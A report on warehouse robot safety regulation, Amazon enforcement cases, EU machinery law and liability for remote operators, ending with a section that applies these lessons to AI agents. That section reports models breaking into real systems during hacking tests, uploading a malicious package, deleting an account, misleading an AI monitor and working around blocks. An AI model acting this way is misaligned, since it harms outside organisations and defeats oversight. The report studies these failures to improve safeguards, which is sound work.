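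In December 2022, OSHA cited Amazon for failing to log injuries properly at all six sites. In January 2023, it issued the first ergonomic citations, for jobs that strain the body, under the general duty clause. *Amazon Cited By OSHA Based On SDNY Referrals For Serious Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists frequent lifting, heavy items, awkward postures and long hours among the causes. OSHA also cited the Deltona site for the danger of boxes falling on workers. Douglas Parker, then head of OSHA, said the inspections had found work processes "designed for speed but not safety."

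Amazon contested the citations. By late 2024 there were ten cases at ten sites, with trials due to begin in January 2025. They would be heard by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that rules on employers' challenges to citations. A judge there had already ruled that OSHA could seek changes at Amazon's sites nationwide, so the outcome of one case could have affected far more than one site.

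### The December 2024 settlement

Amazon and the Labor Department settled on December 18, 2024, before any of the trials. Under OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the department withdrew 10 of the 11 disputed citation items. The remaining item concerned workers who sorted televisions on a loading dock in Waukegan. OSHA alleged that Amazon had not properly carried out its own policies on lifting in teams, using pallet jacks, and tilting and sliding heavy items. Amazon did not admit to this or any other allegation.

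The penalty for that item rose from $15,625 to $145,000. The US Department of Labor said the new penalty was more than 90 percent of what OSHA had assessed in the ergonomics citations, but it is about 85 percent of the $169,644 originally assessed for all 11 items. The department's figure is correct if it excludes one $13,394 item at Deltona, presumably the one about falling boxes. Either amount is trivial for a company of Amazon's size, so the settlement matters mainly for what Amazon agreed to do.

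Amazon agreed to give each covered site an ergonomics lead, although one person may serve several sites. A corporate team screens each type of job for strain and studies the riskier ones in more detail. The lead uses those results to write a risk assessment for the building within 90 days of its opening, then updates it every year and whenever a change to a job increases the risk. The lead must also make feasible local improvements. Employees receive training and have several ways to raise concerns, one of them anonymous.

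In most of the settlement's commitments, Amazon promises to "continue" something it was already doing. The main effect was to make those practices enforceable at nearly every kind of Amazon warehouse under federal jurisdiction, including the robotic ones.

OSHA also gained access to check compliance. Amazon agreed that, at the ten cited sites, it would not insist on a warrant for monitoring inspections or a subpoena for relevant documents that are not legally privileged. Managers have to be available as witnesses. OSHA and Amazon meet twice a year to discuss injury trends and trials of new equipment.

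In return, Amazon got a chance to respond before most new ergonomic citations at any covered site. When OSHA receives a complaint about strain, it emails the company, which has two weeks to send its risk assessments and describe any improvements. If OSHA is satisfied, it doesn't inspect or issue a citation. It can skip this process in cases of death, hospital admission, imminent danger or possible retaliation.

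The process doesn't cover robot collisions. If a worker complained about both a sore shoulder and a robot that had nearly hit someone, OSHA would email Amazon about the shoulder and handle the near miss through its ordinary procedures.

### Whether the settlement is still in force

The two-year term runs until about December 18, 2026, unless the parties ended it early or extended it. Either side could seek to end it after the first year. A side that wanted a third year had to give notice at least 60 days before the term ended, which means by about October 19, 2026. Neither side appears to have announced either change. OSHA's online list, *Corporate-Wide Settlement Agreements*, still included Amazon in August 2026, but it also includes expired agreements.

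If the settlement expires, OSHA will lose the twice-yearly meetings and its easier access to the ten sites. It will also no longer have to email Amazon and wait two weeks before acting on an ordinary complaint about strain. The general duty clause will still apply because, under the agreement, withdrawing the citations does not change how the government interprets the clause.

### The prosecutors' inquiry into injury reporting

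The prosecutors who made the referrals also opened a civil inquiry into whether Amazon hid injuries from OSHA and others. They are examining whether the company misled lenders about its injuries and safety record to obtain credit. A false statement to a lender can be fraud even if the warehouse broke no safety rule.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York uses a web form, *SDNY Amazon Warehouse Investigation*, to ask workers about hazards, required work rates, pace and injury reporting. The form also invites staff from AmCare, Amazon's on-site first-aid service, to come forward. They could help show whether the injury log is missing injuries that should have been recorded.

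The Labor Department said in December 2024 that the inquiry was ongoing, and the prosecutors do not appear to have announced an outcome since. Amazon has rejected a similar accusation from the Senate committee about its injury data.

### The Washington case that Amazon won

Washington State runs its own workplace safety program through its Department of Labor and Industries. The department issued four citations covering three Amazon sites, alleging that repetitive motions and a fast pace put workers at risk. In the last citation, the department accused Amazon of willfully putting workers at risk because it had cited the company for similar reasons before.

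Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four in July 2024 after a yearlong hearing. Amazon told Insurance Journal (2024) that the judge had found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that Pfeifer credited Amazon with a robust safety program and found the state "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs.

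The state disagreed, arguing that none of its earlier cases had involved injuries on anything like this scale, according to the Bend Bulletin. In October 2024, the appeals board refused to review the decision. The state then planned to take the case to superior court, which could retry it using the record from the original hearing. No later decision appears to have changed the outcome.

The ruling shows how hard it is to build a legal case from an injury rate. A high rate shows that many people are getting hurt, but not which task is hurting them or which change would help. Regulators might make a stronger case by comparing injuries at robotic picking stations before and after managers raised the target, using stations with the same layout and similar goods. The ruling found only that the state had failed to prove the pace was hazardous, not that the pace was safe.

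### The Senate report and the New York investigation

A Senate committee can demand documents and publish what it finds, but it cannot issue a safety citation. Sanders had already reached firm conclusions when he opened the committee's investigation of Amazon. He accused the company in *Letter from HELP Chairman Sanders to Andy Jassy, Amazon CEO* of a "calculated decision" not to protect workers adequately, and criticized practices from workstation design to medical care. The internal Amazon documents behind the December 2024 report are therefore better evidence than the committee's commentary.

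Amazon disputes what those documents show. It says it did not adopt the recommendations of Project Soteria, an internal study of injuries and pace, because a second team found the work invalid. Another project, Elderwand, tested short breaks to prevent strain, and Amazon says they were ineffective. The company also said the committee interviewed fewer than 150 of its 800,000 hourly workers. That is a fair reason not to treat the interviews as representative, but it doesn't affect the studies. To judge those, outsiders would need to see both the original analysis and the review that rejected it.

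New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act of 2022 restricts productivity quotas and requires employers to disclose them, and its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024 requires programs to prevent strain injuries. On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor, worker advocacy and community groups asked the state's labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026).

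*After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse*, from Open Society Foundations, reports that the department opened an investigation in early November into JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. Workers there say Amazon has sidestepped one of the laws and ignored the other. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, had to grab items repeatedly from a metal shelf and developed trigger finger, a condition in which a finger gets stuck in one position. He was out of work for nearly a year and a half.

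Open Society Foundations supports the union's campaign, so its article is better evidence that the state is investigating Amazon than that Amazon broke the law. The state has not yet announced any findings.

### Robot software and remote operators

These cases were about lifting, repetition, pace and injury reporting, not how a robot's software worked or what a remote operator did. Robots appear in the federal settlement only as a safety measure. Amazon lists its continued investment in robotics as a way to reduce repetitive tasks and the movement of heavy materials, and says it had more than 750,000 robots in November 2023.

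In the settlement, Amazon lists among its safety measures algorithms that tell employees to pick and stow items between shoulder and mid-thigh height. An inspector could test this by asking what share of picks fell outside that zone before and after Amazon introduced the algorithms. The inspector could also ask whether the software that sends pods to a station leaves the picker enough time between reaches.

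The focus on strain is understandable because strains are much more common than robot collisions and workers complain about them. When a robot hits someone, OSHA usually deals with a single accident at one site, and the public record may be as brief as the summary of the broken leg in Missouri. Employers therefore have few precedents for whether OSHA would treat, for example, a remote restart without a clear view as a recognized hazard.

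### The inspection program renewed in 2026

OSHA directs some of its inspections through national emphasis programs, which focus on particular industries or hazards. Its *National Emphasis Program on Warehousing and Distribution Center Operations* (2023) took effect in July of that year. OSHA renewed the program on July 31, 2026, and the new version runs until July 31, 2031, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA revises, extends warehouse NEP* (2026).

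OSHA's renewed warehouse program no longer requires inspectors to consider ergonomic and heat hazards on every visit, according to AIHA's *OSHA Renews Emphasis Program Targeting Warehousing, Distribution Center Operations* (2026). It also no longer covers retail stores with high injury rates. Inspectors can still examine ergonomic risks because these remain on the program's list of common hazards, alongside forklifts, storage, blocked exits and fire.

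The change could matter most at picking stations, where people may make the same reach 3,000 times a shift. An inspector who comes to look at forklifts and fire exits may see sturdy shelves and a clear floor and find nothing wrong. Without an automatic check, the inspector is more likely to miss the strain of that repeated reaching unless someone complains or there are signs of it in the injury log.

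The new program may make less difference for driverless vehicles, because it still calls for comprehensive safety inspections and includes powered trucks. It also gives clearer instructions on when OSHA can widen an inspection after a death, a complaint or a referral.

### How often inspectors come

Inspectors rarely visit most warehouses. In *COVID-19* (2023), the US Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audited warehouse inspections from October 2016 to December 2021. OSHA and the state programs inspected an average of 752 warehouses a year, or 4.1 percent of the total. At that rate, the average warehouse would go about 24 years between inspections, although inspectors are more likely to visit sites with complaints or serious injuries.

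Online retailers, some of which also run warehouses, had only 39 inspections a year across more than 31,000 establishments. OSHA could not tell how many of those establishments were warehouses. Of all the inspections in the audit, 82 percent responded to an event such as a complaint or an injury, so a site that prepares only for planned visits is preparing for the less likely kind.

The auditors found that annual warehouse inspections fell by 10 percent between 2017 and 2021 while the number of warehouses grew by 14 percent. The pandemic appears to have caused much of the decline. Inspections rose from 767 in 2017 to 848 in 2019, fell to 624 in 2020 and partly recovered to 688 in 2021. The audit period also ended before the first warehouse emphasis program began in 2023, and that program may have increased the number of planned visits.

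*Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) reports that the inspector general counted 736 federal inspectors in January 2026, down 13 percent from 846 in February 2024. It also cites a letter from six Democratic senators, who said that OSHA inspections across all industries fell by 20 percent from April–September 2024 to the same months of 2025. The senators were criticizing the administration, but they used OSHA's internal statistics. These figures do not show how much warehouse inspections fell.

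### Records to have ready after an incident

An inspector often has to reconstruct an accident days after it happened. Federal law requires some of the records that would help, but many of the details specific to robots are in records that no OSHA rule requires.

| Record | What it can show | Federal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Injury log and incident report | Who was hurt, how and how badly | Required for recordable injuries at most warehouses |
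| Robot and fleet logs | Where the robot was, how fast it was moving and why it stopped | None specific to robots; good practice |
| Operator actions | Who restarted or redirected the robot, and what they could see | None specific to robots; good practice |
| Software version and safety settings | Whether an update or a shorter stop field preceded the accident | None specific to robots; good practice |
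| Risk assessment | Which hazards the site had identified and what it did about them | No general duty to write one for robots, but employers must certify in writing that they assessed hazards when choosing protective equipment |
| Training records | Whether the people involved knew the procedure | Required for lockout and for truck operators; good practice for other robot tasks |
| Lockout procedures and yearly checks | Whether the site had a safe way to service the robot | Required, with narrow exceptions |

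An employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours and a severe injury, such as an amputation, within 24 hours. It must log a recordable injury within seven days and keep injury records for five years. If an inspector asks for the records, the employer has four business hours to provide copies. ALL4's *OSHA Renews National Emphasis Program For Warehousing And Distribution Center Operations* says that inspectors look at injury records for the current year and the previous three.

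Even if no rule required a company to create robot logs, it can't safely delete them. OSHA can subpoena existing records, and destroying evidence after an investigation has begun can be an offense in itself.

A risk assessment can help or hurt an employer. If it identifies a blind corner and the employer does nothing, OSHA can use it to prove that the hazard was recognized. If it led to a speed limit and a camera at the corner, it is good evidence that the employer took the hazard seriously. Skipping the assessment is a poor defense, because the manufacturer's manual or an industry standard may identify the same hazard.

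Once the injured person has received help and the area is safe, staff should take the robot out of service and copy its logs before anyone restarts or updates it. They should also ask the vendor to pause remote updates. Some records disappear quickly. Fleet software may clear a robot's list of recent commands within minutes, and cameras often record over old footage.

The clocks on the robot and the operator's console also have to match. Suppose the robot's log shows that someone entered its stop field at 2:03:10 p.m., and the remote operator's console shows a "continue" command at 2:03:12. If the clocks may differ by up to five seconds, nobody can tell from these times whether the operator sent the command before or after the person stepped in. Synchronizing both systems to the same time server avoids this problem.

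OSHA generally has six months from a violation to issue a citation, so six months is a sensible minimum for keeping routine logs. A robot that records one kilobyte of status data per second produces about 16 gigabytes in that time, and a fleet of 750 produces about 12 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Video at 2 megabits per second takes nearly 4 terabytes per robot over the same period. A site could keep all the status data but save video only from the minutes around each safety stop, collision or human intervention. After an injury, it should keep everything until all investigations and claims have ended.

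## Assigning responsibility among maker, integrator, operator and remote staff

Logs can show who restarted a robot, but not who was responsible for making the restart safe. That may have been the maker, the integrator, the warehouse, or a remote operator who works for one of them. Safety standards divide the work of preventing accidents among these parties, and liability law divides the cost of an accident among them differently.

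### How R15.08 divides the work

The R15.08 standard has separate parts for the maker, the integrator and the user. Under Part 1, the maker documents the conditions in which the robot is safe. This documentation, which ANSI calls "information for use," goes first to the integrator and then to the warehouse. Part 2 covers the integrator's work at the site, and Part 3 requires the user to keep the site within the documented conditions for as long as the robots run.

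The warehouse operator's responsibility lasts longest. The maker can specify a dry floor and the integrator can check for one at installation, but only the operator has staff on site if the roof starts leaking years later.

Duties for users are a recent addition to robot standards. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that ISO's standards do not address them, so US and Canadian experts wrote a separate user part for the robot-arm standard as well.

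A vendor's remote operator doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The vendor may also be the maker, but an operator who restarts a robot during a shift is doing part of the user's job without being able to see the user's site.

### Part 3 and managing change

A3 published the 77-page Part 3 on April 23, 2026. It emphasizes safe use, risk assessment, managing change, and protecting people throughout the machinery's life. The change may be in the robots or in the "current operating environment," meaning the site as it is today, rather than the "specified operating environment" of Part 1. The user's risk assessment has to establish whether today's site still fits the maker's conditions and the integrator's design.

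The figures below are invented, but show how a site can drift out of those limits.

| Condition | Documented limit | On installation day | After a busy autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, sealed concrete | Dry, sealed concrete | New coating, slippery when wet |
| Aisle width | At least 2 m | 2.4 m | 1.8 m, because of overflow pallets |
| View at corners at full speed | At least 1.4 m | 3 m | 1 m, because of a moved rack |
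| Load beyond the robot's front | None | None | 30 cm |
| People on the floor | Trained | All trained | 60 seasonal workers, half of them trained |

With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second needs 1.2 meters to stop. If a person first comes into view 1 meter ahead, the robot hits them at almost 0.8 meters per second, even though its scanner and brakes work properly and nobody has changed its settings.

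Management of change means reviewing a change before it takes effect. A workable procedure for moving racks might be:

1. The person who wants the change describes it and lists the robot routes it affects.
2. A trained colleague compares the new layout with the maker's limits and the integrator's risk assessment.
3. If the layout no longer fits, the site changes the plan, or asks the integrator to change the routes, speed zones or stop fields.
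4. Staff close the area to robots, move the racks and update the map.
5. Staff test a loaded robot at the worst corner, with a test object instead of a person.
6. Everyone who directs robots there, including remote operators, receives the new map and a note of what has moved.
7. A named manager reopens the area and files the record.

A site that changes its layout could easily forget to tell the remote operators, especially if they work for another company. They may then judge a camera image by the old layout.

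The hardest decision is which changes need a review. Staff move pallets all day, so reviewing every move would quickly become unworkable. A reasonable rule is to review any change that will last beyond the shift and that narrows a robot route, blocks the view around a corner, or alters the floor or the loads. If an obstruction will be cleared sooner, a dispatcher can close the aisle in the fleet management system.

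Software updates and new safety settings need a review even if they look minor. If the vendor installs an update overnight, the user may not know about it, so the user needs advance notice and a way to postpone it.

Wear changes a robot more slowly. If aging brakes reduce deceleration from 1.5 to 1.2 meters per second squared, the stopping distance at 1.5 meters per second grows from 1.4 to about 1.6 meters, including the margin. A stop field set on the robot's first day is then too short, so the site should measure stopping distances regularly. When a warehouse sells a used robot, the buyer needs the maker's information and a new risk assessment for the building where the robot will work.

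Part 3 is too new for anyone to know whether sites that follow it have fewer injuries, and a small warehouse may have nobody qualified to carry out the risk assessment. But now that the standard exists, a warehouse can no longer plausibly argue that the industry considers the maker responsible for safety once the robots are running.

### What a remote supervisor may do under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a mobile machine had a driver or operator and set no requirements for remote supervision. Unlike R15.08, the regulation is binding, so makers must meet the safety requirements in its Annex III before selling a robot in the EU.

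Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant." It defines this function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information and gives "limited orders." Nobody has to watch each robot all the time, but the robot must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

The supervisor must get "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of the machine in its travel and working area. The system must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention.

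The supervisor may stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisory function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are working. It must not bypass the safety system, because the robot has to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives the order. If a person is standing in the stop field, pressing "start" should therefore have no effect.

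Steering a robot around a pallet to finish its delivery goes beyond these orders. Someone who guides a machine by remote control is a "driver" under the annex, and other requirements apply, including that the robot must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

The condition about seeing the working area is unclear because it covers stopping a robot as well as starting it. Read literally, it would keep a supervisor from stopping a robot whose camera had failed. Other provisions require that nothing impede a stop, so a sensible maker will require a clear view only for starting and moving the robot.

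It is also unclear whether a lost connection makes the supervisory function inactive. If it does, robots could no longer continue to the last cleared point on their route, although VDA 5050 allows this. Correcting a lost robot's position on the map, a common form of remote guidance, does not obviously count as a stop, a start or a move to safety.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation may answer some of these questions. IBF Solutions' *Short information* describes separate drafting groups for autonomous mobile machines and for substantial modification. According to MEG (2025), the minutes of the Commission's machinery expert group, the guide will offer examples and good practice but will not be binding. It was still being drafted in April 2026, according to the draft minutes in MEG (2026).

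### Who counts as the manufacturer after a change

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the requirements. A physical or digital modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

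It must also require one of two remedies: a guard or protective device that involves changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Applied to warehouse robots, the definition probably gives these results:

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse mounts an arm on a mobile robot and connects a new scanner to the safety controller | Probably | New hazards require a new protective device |
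| The maker installs an update it had planned and assessed | No | The maker foresaw it |
| A technician replaces a worn brake with the same type | No | It is a repair that preserves compliance |
| A technician shortens the stop fields | Probably not | The remedy is to restore the setting, not to add a device |
| The warehouse moves its racks | Probably not | The building has changed, but the robot hasn't |

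The shortened stop fields show a weakness in the definition, because they make the robot more dangerous but may not make the warehouse its manufacturer. The warehouse would still be responsible for the change as an employer under workplace safety law.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They become the manufacturer if they modify a robot in a way that might affect its compliance, or sell it under their own name. An integrator that also distributes robots could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties by making a change that the warehouse could make without taking them on.

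The *Ixxat whitepaper Machinery Regulation* from HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial networking equipment, warns users that they become the manufacturer of the overall system if they add a new type of machine and a risk analysis finds new or greater hazards for that system. This is a cautious reading, because the regulation sets further conditions and can limit the manufacturer's duties to the machines affected.

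The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) explain that companies that build robots for their own use are also manufacturers. Amazon will therefore be both manufacturer and employer when it launches the new Proteus in Europe, as it plans to do. Any Proteus it first puts into service there from January 20 will have to meet the new rules.

### The January deadline, logs and the AI Act

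Robots placed on the market up to January 19, 2027, have to meet the old directive, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and any placed on the market later have to meet the new regulation. A warehouse that adds robots of the same model in February 2027 may therefore have one fleet under two sets of rules.

The new rules require records that US law does not require for robots. A robot must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after an upload. But the log exists "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies, so an injured worker may need another legal route to obtain it. "Intervention" also seems to mean tampering with or changing software, which may exclude an ordinary remote restart.

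In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone these requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would not be ready until late 2026. When the EU amended the regulation in July, it changed neither these requirements nor the start date.

That amendment did change how the regulation relates to the EU AI Act. Previously, both laws could have covered an AI system that detected people for a robot's safety function. Since July 27, 2026, the technical requirements for such systems have come under the Machinery Regulation instead, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available,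 makers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The provisions the European Union carried over include designing for human oversight, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. They do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organizations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI in warehouse robots, that duty will have to come from workplace safety law or contracts.

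### One accident, followed through the chain

Suppose a warehouse moves some racks to make room for holiday stock. A week later, a robot stops because its surroundings no longer match its map. A vendor's operator in another country sees an empty aisle on the forward camera, corrects the robot's position and tells it to continue. As the robot picks up speed, a worker steps out from behind one of the moved racks, 1 meter in front of it. The robot hits the worker and breaks their leg.

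The table gives the main points each party would need to establish to win or defend a claim.

| Party | In the United States | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | For workers' compensation, that the injury arose from work; for a lawsuit, that another company's negligence or defective product caused it | The conditions for national accident benefits; for a product claim, a defect, an injury and a link between them |
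| Warehouse | Usually no defense based on fault against a compensation claim | That it assessed the risks of the new layout |
| Maker | That the design and warnings were adequate for foreseeable use | That the robot met Annex III and was not defective |
| Integrator | That its speed zones and stop fields suited the site it received | The same, and a manufacturer's duties if it substantially modified the robot |
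| Remote-service vendor | That it gave the operator adequate training, information and time, and that the operator acted with reasonable care | The same under national negligence law, and a manufacturer's duties if it also made the robot |

In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay the worker's medical costs and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, the worker generally cannot sue the employer for negligence, but can sue the maker, the integrator or the vendor. If the remote operator worked for the warehouse, as Amazon's staff in Tempe do, the operator would be a co-worker, and most states would usually bar a negligence claim against the operator too. Whether the worker can sue over a remote operator's mistake can therefore depend on who employs the operator.

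The maker would argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that the warehouse used it outside its documented conditions. The worker's lawyers could reasonably reply that warehouses often move racks, and that this robot had already detected that its surroundings didn't match the map. A safer design might have kept it at very low speed until someone on the floor had checked the area. Part 3 of R15.08 could help both sides, since it makes managing change the user's job but also shows that the industry expected layouts to change.

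US courts have not settled how to treat remote help that is partly software and partly a person's judgment. The classification matters because the worker usually has to prove that someone was careless if the failure lies in a service, but may not have to if the court treats the restart system as a defective product. If the operator is abroad, it may also be harder to obtain testimony or enforce a judgment, which makes a vendor with offices in the United States easier to sue than a foreign subcontractor.

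If the accident happened in the EU, the law of the country where the worker was hurt would usually govern the injury claim. A new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. It also covers some digital services that a product needs to work, but it is unclear whether these include a human operator's decision.

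Under the Machinery Regulation, a forward camera that cannot show a person behind a rack hardly provides a "complete" view of the working area. If the system allowed a restart anyway, that may be a design fault, for which the maker is responsible. The maker could answer that no camera can show what is around every corner and that the robot's own safety functions have to respond to anyone who steps out. But those functions also failed, because the robot was moving too fast for its limited view.

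Following an old standard may not be enough to protect makers from liability. Until harmonized standards (European standards that give makers a presumption of compliance) are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology.

### What a contract can change

A contract can shift the final cost to another party. A vendor may require the warehouse to reimburse it for any damages that result from an unreported layout change. Where state law allows this, the warehouse could pay indirectly for an accident even though the worker could not sue it as the employer.

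Contracts for remote operation are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell which terms are common. In this case, the most useful term would be a duty to tell the vendor about a layout change before robots return to the area. The contract should also state who owns the logs and video, how long each side keeps them, and how quickly the other side can get a copy after an injury.

Response-time terms need careful wording. If the vendor pays a penalty whenever a robot stands still for more than two minutes, an operator who stops to radio the floor can cost the vendor money. It is safer to measure how quickly an operator answers and to exclude the time spent checking that people are clear of the robot.

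### Blame and control

An investigator will find the operator's command in the logs, a few seconds before the injury, but a decision to move the racks may be in an email from the week before. This makes it easy to treat the last human action as the main cause, even if the operator had little chance of preventing the accident.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control takes the blame for the failure of a larger system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the best-known example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some blame was justified. But federal investigators also criticized Uber for poor oversight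 of its drivers and for doing too little about complacency, a predictable result of watching a machine that usually works.

The nearest worker can take the blame in a similar way. After the death at the Washington bottling warehouse, for example, investigators recommended no changes to the vehicle's design. EU law gives designers more of the responsibility. Annex III directs them to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration," so if a system depends on someone watching screens for a whole shift, its maker has a design problem.

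The case for naming a responsible person is still strong. When a whole team is responsible, each member can assume someone else has made the check. At Andover, staff fought the fire for half an hour before anyone called the fire service. Lockout works partly because each lock belongs to one person, who knows nobody else will remove it.

A worker who locks out a machine controls its power, but a remote operator who signs for a restart may have only one camera, an outdated map and a queue of waiting robots. Naming the operator as responsible does little for safety unless they can see the area or contact someone who can, have time to check, and can refuse without a penalty.

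That time affects staffing. In the earlier example, one operator handled 30 calls an hour from 60 robots, at 90 seconds each. If a radio check adds a minute to every call, an hour's calls take 75 minutes to handle. To keep the operator busy 75 percent of the time, the site would have to cut the number of robots per operator to 36. If a company makes operators responsible for checking the floor but leaves them with 60 robots each, they can't do all the checks.

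A manager can test whether operators have real control by counting how often they refuse to restart a robot. If they have approved 10,000 restarts and refused none, either every area was clear or the approval has become a formality. The manager could find out which by staging a few restarts with the robot's drive locked out and a test dummy just outside the camera's view.

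## Applying these practices to AI agents

AI agents can't physically hit people as warehouse robots can, but they can delete a database, pay the wrong invoice or break into a company's computers. Four warehouse practices have counterparts for agents: enforcing limits outside the software that plans the work, keeping a stopped system stopped until a person resets it, staffing for the expected number of help requests, and dividing duties among maker, integrator and user. The evidence on how well these work for agents is recent, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

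### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real organizations' systems during tests of hacking skills. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted an account.

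A test environment shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, and the model broke into an unrelated system while looking for the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for giving up failed, and the model then entered an outsider's machine.

These models were told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. So the incidents are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often office agents cause harm.

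### Permissions outside the model

The nearest equivalent of a robot's safety controller is a permission that the operating system, network or database enforces. An agent with no route to the internet can't upload anything there, whatever its model outputs. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and this is hard to dispute because every attack went through the open connection.

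A written instruction protects much less. Anthropic replayed moments just before harmful actions in the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the latest thing in its context, 55 percent when it had taken one more step since the reminder, and 40 percent after three steps.

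A safeguard also needs information that doesn't come from the system it supervises. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A robot's safety controller avoids this problem because it measures the robot's speed itself.

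The comparison starts to fail when someone has to list what the machine may do. A mobile robot can drive, lift and lower, and one stop field protects people on every route it might plan. An agent that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything the computer can. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview study of software practitioners, points out that agents rely on operating-system permissions that were not designed for fine distinctions between actions. An agent may also respond to a refusal by finding another way to finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 tried many email providers until it found one that PyPI had not blocked.

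People also loosen the limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5 percent of active command-line users had let the agent run any command without asking by June 2026. Another 43 percent had approved whole programming tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A technician who shortens a robot's stop field to prevent nuisance stops makes a similar trade, but can at least measure how much floor the field no longer covers.

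Auto mode is meant to fill this gap with an AI classifier that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. In one experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. That is useful, but a laser scanner that missed one person in nine would not be acceptable as a safety-rated function. An AI check therefore needs to be backed by a hard limit that still applies when the check misses something.

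Even a hard limit helps only if someone sets it in the right place. In separate tests of Mythos 5, staff at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, a standard practice that the institute has since changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

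### Stops that hold, and the harm from stopping halfway

Many stops for agents work more like protective stops than emergency stops, because nobody has to reset them. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps running and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that can end when a timer runs out. That is reasonable when an agent is waiting for a slow database, but when it is waiting for a person's decision, silence should count as a refusal, as it does in the design *Right to History* (2026) describes.

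Agents also need a working way to stop themselves. The early Opus 4.6 recognized that its task had become impossible and used the abort command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic later replayed the research model's incident with a clear, penalty-free way to quit. The research model quit every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. When the replay started after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten steps only 40 percent of the time. A team should therefore test the abort command before each deployment, as a warehouse tests its stop buttons, and offer the agent a way to quit as soon as a task becomes impossible.

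But stopping a software agent can do harm. An agent halted between two steps can leave a customer charged for an order that doesn't exist, much as a humanoid robot can fall when it loses power. Stopping an agent also doesn't retrieve what it has already sent out. The malicious package could have kept infecting computers after Mythos 5 stopped, until PyPI removed it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that sends a payment request but never gets the reply. If the agent stops there, nobody knows whether the vendor has been paid, and if it tries again, it may pay twice. Their system, EffectMatch, makes database changes provisionally, compares them with what a person or company policy approved, and makes them permanent only if the two match. In a test on 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and prevented every incorrect change.

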